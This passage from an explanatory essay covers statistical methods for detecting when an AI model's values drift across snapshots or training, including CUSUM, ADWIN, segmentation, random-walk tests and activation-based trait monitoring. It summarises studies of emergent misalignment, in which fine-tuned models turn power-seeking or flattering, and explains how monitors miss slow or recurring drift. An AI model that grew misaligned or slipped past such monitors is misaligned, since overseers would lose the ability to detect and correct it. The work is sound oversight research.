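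Chance can make a reference misleading even if the company has only one. Developers often save several checkpoints and keep the one with the best test score. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) found that checkpoints chosen this way scored 1.3 to 3.3 points higher, on average, on the questions used to choose them than on separate questions. When they reused those scores to evaluate an updated model, the update looked 1.1 to 1.8 points worse than it was. They show how to use this bias as a safeguard, since it makes a company less likely to approve a bad update. But it can mislead someone measuring drift, because the next version can seem to have declined when the reference had only scored high by luck.

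Naming the reference in advance keeps the company from choosing the most striking comparison. If it needs several references, it can make the test for each one stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With twenty references, each difference must be significant at the 0.25% level, or about 3.0 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The minimum detectable drift rises from 2.8 to about 3.9 standard errors, so the company would need 57 questions to detect the same drift it could previously detect with 30.

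Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real changes. It tests the strongest result at 5% divided by twenty, the next at 5% divided by nineteen, and so on, stopping at the first result that misses its threshold. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards, by either method. The correction has to count every comparison the company made, including those it doesn't publish. *evalci* (2026) describes software that runs all the pairwise comparisons and corrects for them automatically.

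Correcting the threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't correct the measured size of the gap. To correct that, the company needs to measure the gap on questions it didn't use to choose the reference. It can use half of its questions to find the reference with the largest gap and the other half to measure that gap, much as Xu and colleagues did to check their estimates. If the company chose version one because that version scored high, it should test version one again on new questions and use the new score as the reference.

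## Finding when a change began

Suppose the company has shown that version twenty is less honest than version one, by more than chance would explain. Any of the nineteen updates between them could be responsible. If the company can trace the drop to the update between versions four and five, it knows which training data to inspect and which customers received the less honest model. It also knows which snapshots predate the change and could serve as references for measuring it.

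The company needs a score for each snapshot in a series, because comparing only two snapshots can't show when a change began. It can then look for a *change point*, the place in the series where the model's behaviour shifts, either by checking each score as it comes in or by searching the whole series afterwards.

### Adding up small shortfalls

Suppose an unchanged model's honesty scores average 90, with a standard deviation of 2 from chance. To limit false alarms, a company might react only to scores below 84, three standard deviations under the average. An unchanged model would cause a false alarm about once in 740 snapshots. But after a lasting fall of two points, the alarm would take 44 snapshots on average to go off, because the company checks each score separately and doesn't take account of a run of slightly low ones.

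The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls instead. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting the output of industrial processes. To detect a fall, one calculates

S(*t*) = max(0, S(*t* − 1) + baseline − *x*(*t*) − *k*)

where *x*(*t*) is the score of snapshot *t*. The sum starts at zero, and an alarm goes off when it passes a chosen level. Subtracting the allowance *k* each time keeps ordinary variation from building up. The sum never goes below zero, so a run of good scores can't offset a later decline. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best allowance is half the size of the shift one wants to detect.

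If the company wants to catch a fall of two points, it sets *k* at 1. With a baseline of 90 and an alarm above 8, eleven snapshots might give these results:

| Snapshot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 91 | 89 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 89 | 87 | 88 | 86 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | **10** |

The alarm goes off at the eleventh snapshot, although no score is more than two standard deviations from 90. To date the change, the company finds the last snapshot where the sum was zero, the fourth. The fall therefore probably began with the update that produced the fifth.

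This works because the sum, when it is above zero, equals the largest total you can get by choosing a starting point and adding up everything from there on. Here, starting from the fifth snapshot gives 10. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same property to find the step at which a language model becomes confident of its answer.

The date is only a best estimate, since starting from the sixth snapshot gives 9 and starting from the seventh gives 8. Assuming the true fall was exactly two points and the chance variation follows a bell curve, these scores are only about 1.6 times as probable if the change came just before the fifth snapshot as if it came just before the sixth. The company should start with the update that produced the fifth snapshot but also inspect the next two updates.

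### Fewer false alarms mean a longer delay

A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. For the company's scores, the averages are roughly:

| Alarm above | Snapshots before a false alarm | Snapshots needed to detect a two-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 340 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 930 | 10.4 |

Better mathematics can't remove this trade-off. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which uses these methods to detect when a model starts making things up, explains that there is a theoretical minimum delay for any given rate of false alarms. CUSUM comes close to that minimum when false alarms are very rare.

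A company that monitors twelve traits in this way should expect a false alarm about every 28 snapshots, even if each trait produces only one in 340. These averages also assume that chance errors in successive scores are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends monitoring deployed models for changes in properties such as refusals and fairness, but warns that their interactions depend on one another, for example because users adapt to earlier answers. If a low score tends to be followed by another for reasons unrelated to the model, the sum will build up by chance more often.

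### A baseline that already contains the change

The company's result depends on the baseline of 90. Suppose a new team takes over after the eighth snapshot and uses the average of the last four scores, 88, as its baseline because those scores are recent and look stable. The remaining scores of 87, 88 and 86 then give sums of 0, 0 and 1, so no alarm goes off.

Waiting longer probably wouldn't help. If the model's scores stay around 88, each new score lowers the sum by one point on average, so the sum keeps returning to zero. The new team has the same problem as the staff who made version five their reference after the model had already become more flattering.

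Even a baseline chosen honestly can be wrong by chance. The average of four scores has a standard error of one point here, which is as large as the allowance. If the company sets the baseline one point too high, an unchanged model will trigger a false alarm about every 27 snapshots instead of every 340. If it sets the baseline one point too low, a two-point fall will take about 27 snapshots to detect instead of about eight. This is another reason to test the reference several times.

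*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) describes an experiment with a contaminated baseline. Three language models had to track budgets, stock and similar records over 100-turn conversations. In some conversations the questions became harder at set points, and Şenol tested whether CUSUM, ADWIN and other detectors would flag the change. Conversations of constant difficulty were supposed to provide a baseline of normal scores.

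But accuracy fell across those conversations too, from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after the twentieth, as the models' own earlier replies accumulated. When applied to accuracy, most of the detectors had no setting that kept false alarms down to 5%, because accuracy was falling even in the supposedly normal conversations. Detectors applied to other measures caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

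When Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the records, most of the early collapse disappeared. Single conversations still gave too little information to detect the scheduled changes reliably. Pooling conversations in groups of six let CUSUM detect the changes in all three types of schedule, in both models used to check the method. But each model had only two pooled groups without a scheduled change, too few to establish the false-alarm rate. The experiment measured accuracy within a conversation rather than values across versions, but a company that starts monitoring after a decline has begun faces the same difficulty.

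### A window that changes length

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", doesn't need a baseline from outside. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it for long streams of data in which nobody knows beforehand how fast things will change. It works as follows:

1. Add the newest score to a window of earlier scores.
2. Split the window at every possible point and compare the average of the older part with the average of the newer part.
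3. If the averages at some split differ by more than chance would explain, report a change and drop the oldest scores until no split shows such a difference.
4. Otherwise, keep all the scores and wait for the next one.

The window therefore grows while the scores are stable, which makes its average more precise, and shrinks after a change. For scores between 0 and 1, the basic version requires a difference of at least

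√(ln(4*n*/*δ*) / 2*m*), where 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁

Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of scores in the two parts, *n* is their total, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. The required difference is larger when either part is short, since the average of a few scores is unreliable.

ADWIN is a poor choice for the company's eleven snapshots. Splitting them after the fourth gives the largest difference in average score, with 90.5 before the split and 87.6 after. But with *δ* at 5%, the formula requires a difference of 115 points on a 100-point scale. The threshold is this high because the formula assumes nothing about how the scores vary within their range. A refined version uses their actual variance and needs less data, but it still suits thousands of scored conversations better than a dozen releases.

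Mistakes in the software can also go unnoticed. Şenol's first ADWIN program left out the variance term and never raised an alarm, which could easily have looked like evidence of stability. Correcting it didn't change the study's conclusions. A company can catch such errors by adding an artificial drop to old scores and checking that the detector finds it.

*Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2022) describes a common way to date a change, which is to split the series where the difference between the two sides is largest. This can mislead in a short series. Splitting the company's scores after the tenth snapshot gives a difference of 2.90 points, almost the same as the 2.93 points after the fourth, but the 2.90 depends entirely on the final score of 86. The comparison therefore has to allow for the number of scores on each side.

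### Dividing a finished series into segments

If the company already has all its readings, it can look for the set of breaks that best explains them. This is called *offline segmentation*. Each segment has a cost, which measures how poorly a single value describes the scores in it. More breaks always fit the scores at least as well, so each one carries a penalty. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, give the usual form:

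total = sum of the segment costs + *β* × number of breaks

One simple cost is the sum of squared distances from the segment's average. A common penalty, the Schwarz criterion, depends on how many quantities a break adds to the description. Counting the position of the break and the new average as two quantities, *β* is 2 × ln(11) × 2², or 19.2, for eleven scores with a standard deviation of 2. The best results for the company's series are:

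| Breaks | Segment costs | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 0 | 32.5 |
| After the fourth snapshot | 10.7 | 19.2 | **29.9** |
| After the third and fourth | 7.7 | 38.4 | 46.1 |

A single break after the fourth snapshot has the lowest total, which agrees with CUSUM. But the margin is small, and with any penalty above 21.8 the method would report no break. The company should therefore choose the penalty before looking at the scores.

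Eleven snapshots can be divided in only 1,024 ways, so a computer can try them all. Longer series need a faster method, such as Killick and colleagues' PELT. It goes through the series one reading at a time and finds the best position for the most recent break, reusing the best solutions it already found for earlier readings. It drops any position that can no longer be the best, which saves time without changing the answer. In their simulations, PELT was substantially more accurate than binary segmentation, a popular shortcut that splits the series in two and then tries to split each part again.

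Segmentation doesn't need a trusted baseline, so it is attractive when every early snapshot is suspect. But it finds only where the series breaks, not which side is sound. If you reverse the order of the eleven scores, the fall becomes a rise, but the break stays between the same two snapshots and the segmentation fits equally well.

A series without breaks also doesn't show whether the model's behavior was good. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applied CUSUM and segmentation to checkpoints from a model's training to find when it began to treat grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differently. Some kinds of sentence showed no break, so the size of the difference was needed to tell whether the model had separated the two from the start or never had. Similarly, a model that was equally dishonest in every snapshot would produce a steady series.

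### Methods designed to forget

Many of these detectors come from research on concept drift, which often has a different purpose, to keep a system accurate as its data changes. A bank's fraud detector, for example, has to recognize new kinds of fraud, and old transactions can make it less accurate. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues review ways for such a system to adapt in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, say the usual response to an alarm is to discard old data and retrain on recent data. *Data stream mining for predicting software build outcomes using source code metrics* (2016) calls the scores that ADWIN drops "stale".

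Someone monitoring an agent's values for drift wants to keep those scores. A fraud detector should adapt as the world changes, but the company wants to know whether its model has drifted from the version it approved. If ADWIN drops the honesty scores from before a decline, the lower scores become the baseline, just as they do when a company replaces its reference after every alarm.

In their survey, Hinder and colleagues distinguish keeping a predictor accurate from monitoring a system. Detectors built for the first task often track the predictor's error rate. They consider this rate generally unsuitable for monitoring because many changes don't affect it. The error rate can even fall as a model's values get worse. For example, if users' ratings define the right answer and users enjoy flattery, a model that becomes more flattering will seem to make fewer errors.

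In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied a similar conflict in groups of AI agents that learn from one another. A fixed baseline raised alarms about legitimate learning, while a baseline that moved with recent data could miss an agent that turned harmful slowly enough. Using CUSUM with the moving baseline doesn't solve this, since the baseline eventually adjusts to any lasting shift. They conjecture that no monitor can avoid both problems.

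The company can still use these detectors if it archives every reading and keeps the original baseline after an alarm. It can then start a second sum from the new level to catch any further change.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Khan and Sadaoui distinguish several types of change over time. A *sudden* change replaces the old behaviour at once. In a *gradual* change, the old and new behaviours alternate for a while, with the new one becoming more common. In an *incremental* change, the behaviour passes through intermediate stages. A *recurring* change brings back behaviour that had disappeared.

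An average score doesn't show whether a change is gradual or incremental. If a model's honesty score falls slowly from 90 to 80, the change may be gradual, with the model giving the same kinds of dishonest answer more and more often, or incremental, with all its answers becoming slightly less frank. The company has to read the answers to find out which.

CUSUM detects large sudden changes quickly. If the company's model dropped from 90 to 80, the sum would reach 9 on the next snapshot and set off the alarm. CUSUM also detects slow declines, but it dates them too late. If the score fell by a tenth of a point with each update, with no chance variation, the shortfall wouldn't exceed the allowance until the eleventh update, and the alarm would go off after the twenty-third. Because the sum was last at zero after the tenth update, the company would wrongly conclude that the first ten caused no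 decline.

Segmentation has a different problem with slow change, because it models scores as level between breaks. The person who gives away one percentage point less of her income each year doesn't change course in any one year. Segmentation would show her record as level stretches separated by sudden drops, and she might waste time trying to remember what happened at each drop.

According to Khan and Sadaoui, the Drift Detection Method, which counts errors, works better for sudden changes, while the Early Drift Detection Method, which measures the distance between consecutive errors, works better for gradual changes at a moderate pace. The Early Drift Detection Method is also more sensitive to noise, so it gives more false alarms.

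Any of these methods can easily miss recurring changes. If the company's scores alternate between 90 and 88, CUSUM subtracts one point and then adds one, so the sum never exceeds 1. Segmentation would need a break after every snapshot, and the two parts of ADWIN's window would have nearly equal averages. To find such a pattern, the company should group the scores by a possible cause, such as the time of day or the server.

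Requiring a change to last has a similar drawback, because the test then misses brief changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes daily checks of 53 models that customers pay to use over the internet. The researchers chose prompts for which each model was almost equally likely to give different responses, so that even a slight alteration to the model would shift the balance. Each day they compared three new answers to each prompt with fifty reference answers. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in eight models. They counted a change as lasting only if the readings stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four. A model that changed for a weekend and then changed back would have been missed.

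These checks can't show whether a model's values have changed, but the researchers estimate that checking a model every hour would cost only about 50 cents a year. A company could use such a check to decide when to run its full set of honesty questions.

### When misalignment appears during training

Researchers can use checkpoints to date changes within a single training run. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, did this for *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model harmful in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned twelve open models on code with security flaws and, as a control, trained a copy of each on secure code.

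At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how far the model had learned to write insecure code. They had it complete 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and an AI judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. They retrained nearly all the models with a second random seed. Only two of the twelve models became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds, and three others did so with one.

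In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without a significant difference from the control. The figure ranged from 75% to 100% and was at least 90% in five runs. A developer who stopped training then could have kept most of the new skill while avoiding any misalignment that the test could detect.

The 93% refers to how much of the task the model had learned, not the time spent training. In both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint came at step 8 of about 40. Across the seven runs, it came about halfway through training on average. The models learned the task quickly, and the misalignment appeared while further training was adding little to their skill.

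Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the end of training and stopped at the first checkpoint where the difference wasn't statistically significant. This probably dates the onset somewhat late, because a small difference could already have been present at that checkpoint. An equivalence bound would show how large it might have been.

The date also depends on what one measures. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the sentence test showed no significant misalignment until after step 36. But the model's scores on a separate truthfulness test were already falling around step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the task. A developer who dated the change by the sentence test would have treated more than thirty steps of declining truthfulness as part of a sound reference period.

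Misalignment doesn't always appear after a model has learned the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, broad misalignment appeared, on average, after 39% of the task learning. No model could learn 90% of the task without becoming broadly misaligned. They attribute this to the overlap between the training and the test, since bad medical advice is itself a kind of harm. The finding about insecure code therefore doesn't show that the start of training is safe in general.

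More training can also undo an apparent success. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that prevented emergent misalignment during one pass through the training data, but the misalignment returned when training continued. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports better results with another method, with a misalignment rate of 0.024% after a second pass, compared with 25.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. In either case, a measurement after the first pass couldn't have shown the result of the second.

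### How often to save a snapshot

A series of snapshots can't date a change more precisely than the gap between them. Schreiber and Goldstein say they saved a checkpoint every five steps, but most of the steps they report are multiples of four. With either interval, misalignment could have begun anywhere in a gap of about a tenth of the training.

Other changes happen almost entirely before the first checkpoint. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested models every 2,000 steps, or about 8.4 billion tokens, during midtraining. Most models reached their final rate of misalignment relatively early. In one that had already seen many documents about misaligned AI, the rate fell substantially before the first checkpoint. The rise in neutral answers that Bhatia and colleagues found during fine-tuning was also mostly over by their first checkpoint, at step 500.

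Developers should therefore save snapshots more often at the start of each training stage and after any change in the data or training method. One simple schedule is to save after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which would have given Bhatia and colleagues nine snapshots before step 500. The gaps become very wide later, so developers should also save at regular intervals. This would help catch changes like the late misalignment in some of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs.

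The developer can find when a change began without testing every checkpoint. If the first and last of a thousand checkpoints differ, it can test the middle one to see which half contains the change, then test the middle of that half, and so on. About ten tests are enough to find the two neighbouring checkpoints on either side of the change. Each test needs enough questions to give a clear answer, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. The method also assumes a single lasting change. If the model became less honest, recovered and then declined again, the search would find only one of the changes.

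People can't go back and save more snapshots, but they sometimes have other records. The woman who vowed to give away half her income may have written down her reasons only twice, when she made the vow and when she later settled on a tenth. Her bank statements could show the month she began to give less. They wouldn't show whether she had already changed her mind or had only lost her job.

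## Telling movement in one direction from random wandering

An honesty score can move far from its reference through random steps alone. In a *random walk* of sixteen independent steps, each equally likely to be one point up or down, the typical distance from the start is √16, or four points. Such a walk ends at least four points away about 45% of the time, so a company whose score has fallen by four points has no evidence of a trend. A fall of twelve points is three standard deviations, and a random walk ends at least that far away, in either direction, only about once in 240 tries.

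Biologists have the same problem with fossils, where the average size of a shell or tooth may change between layers of rock. *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation* (Mix, 2022) traces the use of random walks as a baseline back to the 1970s. Mix calls a change a "minimal trend" if it is too large to be measurement error, and a "directed trend" only if it is also too large to be random wandering. The company's four-point fall could be a minimal trend, if its test is precise enough, but not a directed trend. Mix also warns that the size of a directed trend indicates how strong the evidence for a push is, not how strong the push is.

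### Testing the average step

To look for a push, the company can subtract each snapshot's score from the next one's and ask whether the average of these steps differs from zero. Hunt, in *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution*, set out a general version of this approach for fossils. It depends on two quantities, the mean of the steps and their variance. As Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026) explain in *Through Time and Across Traits*, the mean determines where a trait goes in the long run and the variance determines how violently it moves on the way. For *n* steps, the test is

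*t* = average step / (standard deviation of the steps / √*n*)

With sixteen steps, a *t* value beyond about 2.1 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. A twelve-point fall gives an average step of −0.75 points. If the steps have a standard deviation of one point, *t* is −3, which is good evidence of movement in one direction. If the standard deviation is three points, *t* is −1, and random wandering could easily produce the same fall.

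The average step is the last score minus the first, divided by *n*. The snapshots in between only help to show how variable the steps are. Following the model for longer therefore makes a push much easier to detect, whereas saving more snapshots over the same period helps only a little. Even then, a weak push is hard to detect. If it moves the score by a tenth of a standard deviation per update, the company needs about 780 updates for an 80% chance of detecting it.

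The test also assumes that the steps are comparable. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* describes evenly spaced rock samples in which the time between neighbors may be less than a thousand years or more than half a million. Similarly, one model release may follow a day of extra training and the next a month. The company should therefore allow more movement between snapshots that have more training between them.

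Clear directional change is uncommon in fossils. Hunt fitted three models to 251 series from 53 lineages, and directional change was the best description of only 5%. Slides from a Paleontological Society short course list 49% for random walks and 46% for stasis, meaning fluctuation around a steady level. Ben-Dor and Barkai report that more sensitive methods raise the directional share to 13%. They also note that researchers have tended to study lineages already thought to show gradual change, so the true share may be lower. These rates don't apply to language models, which developers push in chosen directions, but they are a reason to test for direction before looking for its cause.

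### Noise that looks like movement

Suppose the seventh snapshot scores two points too low by chance. The score will seem to fall by two points at that snapshot and rise by two at the next, even if the model hasn't changed. In general,

measured step = true step + new error − old error

The error in each snapshot therefore enters two successive steps with opposite signs. If the true steps are independent with standard deviation *s*, and the errors are independent with standard deviation *e*, the correlation between successive measured steps is

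−*e*² / (*s*² + 2*e*²)

This correlation is zero if the test has no error and −½ if the model isn't moving at all. The company's eleven honesty scores, which fell from about 90 to about 88 after the fourth snapshot, give a correlation of −0.51. So most of the movement from one snapshot to the next was probably noise, although ten steps are too few to be sure. Real changes can also produce a negative correlation if the staff notice each fall and correct it in the next update. A null test helps to distinguish noise from real changes because it measures *e* directly.

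Noise of this kind makes the simple test too cautious. When the measured steps are added up, every error cancels except those in the first and last snapshots. Suppose *s* is one point and *e* is two. The measured steps then have a standard deviation of three points, so the simple test assumes a typical net movement of 3 × √16, or twelve points. The correct figure is

√(16 × 1² + 2 × 2²) = 4.9 points

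A twelve-point fall looks ordinary by the first calculation, but it is really about 2.4 standard deviations out.

The company could try to estimate both *s* and *e* from the series itself, but *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) shows that this can fail. Ergon simulated a trait with a real trend and took ten samples, with errors as large as those in real fossil data. The estimates of the average step were good, but 397 of 1,000 simulations gave a negative estimate of the step variance, which is impossible for a variance. Four real fossil series also gave negative estimates.

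The usual remedy is to set the variance to zero, but that assumes there is no wandering, so any movement larger than the measurement error will look like a directed trend. A company with a dozen noisy snapshots should therefore estimate *e* from repeated tests and acknowledge that its estimate of *s* is rough.

### Why a fitted line finds false trends

The common test of fitting a straight line to the scores and checking whether it slopes can make a random walk look like a trend. The standard calculation assumes that the scores scatter independently around the line, but in a random walk each snapshot inherits every earlier step. If the third of sixteen updates lowers honesty by several points, it lowers the fourteen snapshots from then on, and the calculation counts that one event as fourteen pieces of evidence for a decline.

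For seventeen snapshots of a pure random walk, the usual formula underestimates the uncertainty in the slope by a factor of nearly five, and a trend appears significant about two-thirds of the time. Collecting more snapshots makes this test worse. With a hundred, the uncertainty is too small by a factor of about twelve, and the false-alarm rate is about 87%.

Replacing the scores with their ranks doesn't solve the problem. Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, measures how consistently later values are higher or lower than earlier ones. Ben-Dor and Barkai point out that a rank correlation tests the sign of a trend but doesn't distinguish a directional walk from an undirected one.

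A better method, generalized least squares, accounts for how much each pair of snapshots has in common. In a random walk, the covariance of two snapshots is the step variance times the number of steps before the earlier one. Measurement error adds to each snapshot's own variance. The fitted slope is close to the average step when wandering dominates, and close to the ordinary least-squares slope when measurement error dominates. Ergon found that this method predicted the true values better than Hunt's model when measurement errors were large.

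No method can reveal much about a weak push from a single history. Ergon also shows two simulated walks with identical settings, an average step of 0.1 and a step variance of 10. Over 1,000 steps the push adds 100 to the trait, but random wandering also typically moves it by 100 in either direction. One walk seems to trend upwards and the other downwards. Someone who had only the second would probably get the direction of the push wrong.

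Developers can tell directed movement from random wandering by repeating the training from the same snapshot with different random seeds. If the training pushes the model in a particular direction, the copies should tend to move the same way. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models to solve arithmetic problems, five times each, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. They then tested how well each copy could predict another copy's answer from part of its written reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained this way did worse on the test than copies trained by supervised fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that each run's language had drifted in its own direction. Qwen's copies did better after reinforcement learning, perhaps because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and had less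 new behaviour to learn.

This evidence is indirect. Outside models also had more trouble following the Llama and Gemma reasoning, so some of the difficulty may have come from generally poor writing. The experiment was also about language, and values may behave differently. A company could apply the same idea to honesty by rerunning a suspect update five times and checking whether the honesty score falls each time. People can't repeat a decade of their lives, so someone who wonders whether her job is making her more cynical has only one series of observations.

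### Steps in many dimensions

Values have more than one dimension. An update might make a model less honest, more helpful and slightly more confident, and one can describe it as a vector with a number for each trait. To compare two steps, *a* and *b*, one calculates their cosine:

cosine = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The cosine of the angle between two steps is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a random walk with no preferred direction, the cosines average zero and are typically about 1/√*d* away from it, where *d* is the number of dimensions. That distance is 0.38 for seven traits and 0.01 for ten thousand, so a small but consistent positive cosine is much stronger evidence of movement in one direction when there are many dimensions. Measurement noise pulls the cosine of neighbouring steps below zero, as it does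 with single scores. The company can avoid this by comparing steps that have no snapshot in common, such as the first and the third.

A more popular method, *principal component analysis*, finds the direction along which the snapshots vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. If the first component carries most of the variance, it is natural to think that the model has been moving along a line. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that the same thing happens in a pure random walk. For a long walk with many more dimensions than steps, the *k*th component's share of the variance is

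6 / (π²*k*²)

In a random walk, the first principal component accounts for about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula that gives these figures.

This happens because neighbouring snapshots share almost all their steps, while the first and last share hardly any. The biggest difference is therefore between early and late snapshots. Plotted over time, the first component follows half a cosine wave from one extreme to the other, which looks like steady progress. The second moves away from its starting value and then returns, as if the model had changed course halfway through. Another random walk would produce the same two curves, but along unrelated axes.

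The method can still be useful, because if there is a constant push, the first component picks out its direction. But that component's share has to be compared with what a random walk would give, not with an equal split among the dimensions. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein examined the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, most components had roughly the shares expected of a random walk. The first had a larger share, especially late in training, which suggests wandering combined with a consistent push.

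They also studied walks with a pull back towards the starting point, similar to the penalty that training often applies for straying from a reference copy. In many dimensions, such a walk moves away until the pull balances the random steps, then keeps wandering at that distance. If each step first removes a tenth of the distance from the start, the walk settles about 2.3 step lengths away. A company that recorded only the distance would see it level off and might conclude that the model had stopped changing, when the model was still moving around the reference.

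### Tracking seven traits during training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether movement inside a model can reveal emergent misalignment. They used versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion weights, and tracked honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, flattery and confidence. The measurement relies on *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a text:

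1. Give the starting model five instructions to show a trait and five to show its opposite, each with the same thirty questions.
2. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is the direction for that trait.
3. At each later checkpoint, have the model read 115 neutral prompts, and measure how far its average activations have moved along each of the seven directions since the start.

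The starting model is therefore a fixed reference that supplies both the zero point and the axes.

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on four datasets, three times each, which gave 48 final drift vectors. One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance among them. Movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. To estimate how much variance the main axis would account for by chance, they gave every drift vector a random direction in the model's activations, kept its original size, and measured it along the seven traits used for the real drift. In 95% of 1,000 such simulations, the main axis accounted for no more than 54.5%. An equal split among the traits, about 14% each, would be a poor baseline because the trait directions overlap and some models moved much further than others.

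The 48 vectors are the end points of separate runs, not successive steps of one run, so the 61% from the random-walk formula isn't the right comparison. The result is good evidence that different kinds of fine-tuning tend to move these models in a common direction. Some of the 78.6% comes from overlap between the traits. When the researchers corrected for this overlap, the share fell to 56.9% for all the models together but stayed above 67% within each model.

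They then trained an alarm for each model to predict misaligned behaviour from the seven numbers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its scorable answers to a separate set of questions to be misaligned. On 468 checkpoints from three datasets not used to train the alarms, the alarms missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and falsely flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Alarms that used only distance along the main axis missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 4.8% of the safe ones. Alarms based on seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

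The alarm gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that reading 115 prompts takes much less work than generating answers and having another model judge them. It is therefore most useful for deciding when to run the full behavioural test.

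The low error rates also depend on conditions staying close to those used to calibrate the alarm. When another model paraphrased the instructions used to find the trait directions, the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose to 8.8%. It rose to about 22% when the researchers updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on. The alarms failed altogether on models that were misaligned from the start.

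### A common direction without harm

On Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the models in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, so the main axis is not a scale of harm. Both had a cosine of about 0.98 with that axis, and only the distance differed. On Mistral and Qwen, harmless training differed from harmful training somewhat in direction as well as distance.

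Distance can't reliably separate harmless from harmful training either. Two Llama runs ended equally far along the axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtly false professional advice did so 29.2% of the time. Their profiles across the seven traits differed, but reducing each profile to a single distance hides the difference.

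Nghiem and colleagues built a control reference to find out what the harmful content itself contributed. For each prompt behind a set of stories endorsing recklessness in extreme sports, they had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story. They then trained each model separately on the two versions. Models trained on the reckless stories gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 0.5% for those trained on the safe stories.

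Even so, the safe stories moved Llama 72% as far as the reckless ones did, and Qwen 65% as far. The alarms that used all seven traits still mostly distinguished the two. They predicted only 21% as much misalignment for the safe Llama copies as for the reckless ones, and 39% as much for Qwen. Across the experiment, they falsely flagged 2 of 216 safe checkpoints and missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones. All six misses were only slightly over the 6% line, but four were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints, so the alarms were less reliable at detecting danger in Qwen than the overall rate suggests.

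Longer training caused more false alarms. The researchers trained the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and the models' behaviour stayed below the 6% line throughout. An alarm based only on distance along the main axis still flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The models had moved, but the alarm didn't account for how long they had been training.

Using all seven traits didn't fix this. Even with the number of training steps added, one version flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints. A simpler alarm worked better. It combined the distance along the main axis, the number of steps and the average distance per step, and its calibration data included a separate long run of harmless training. It flagged none of the Alpaca checkpoints for three of the models and 2.8% for Gemma. It also flagged every dangerous checkpoint in an equally long run on risky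 financial advice. A company that plans a long training run should therefore calibrate its alarm on harmless runs of similar length, because short ones won't show how far a model can move without becoming harmful.

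## Comparing many snapshots when none is known to be sound

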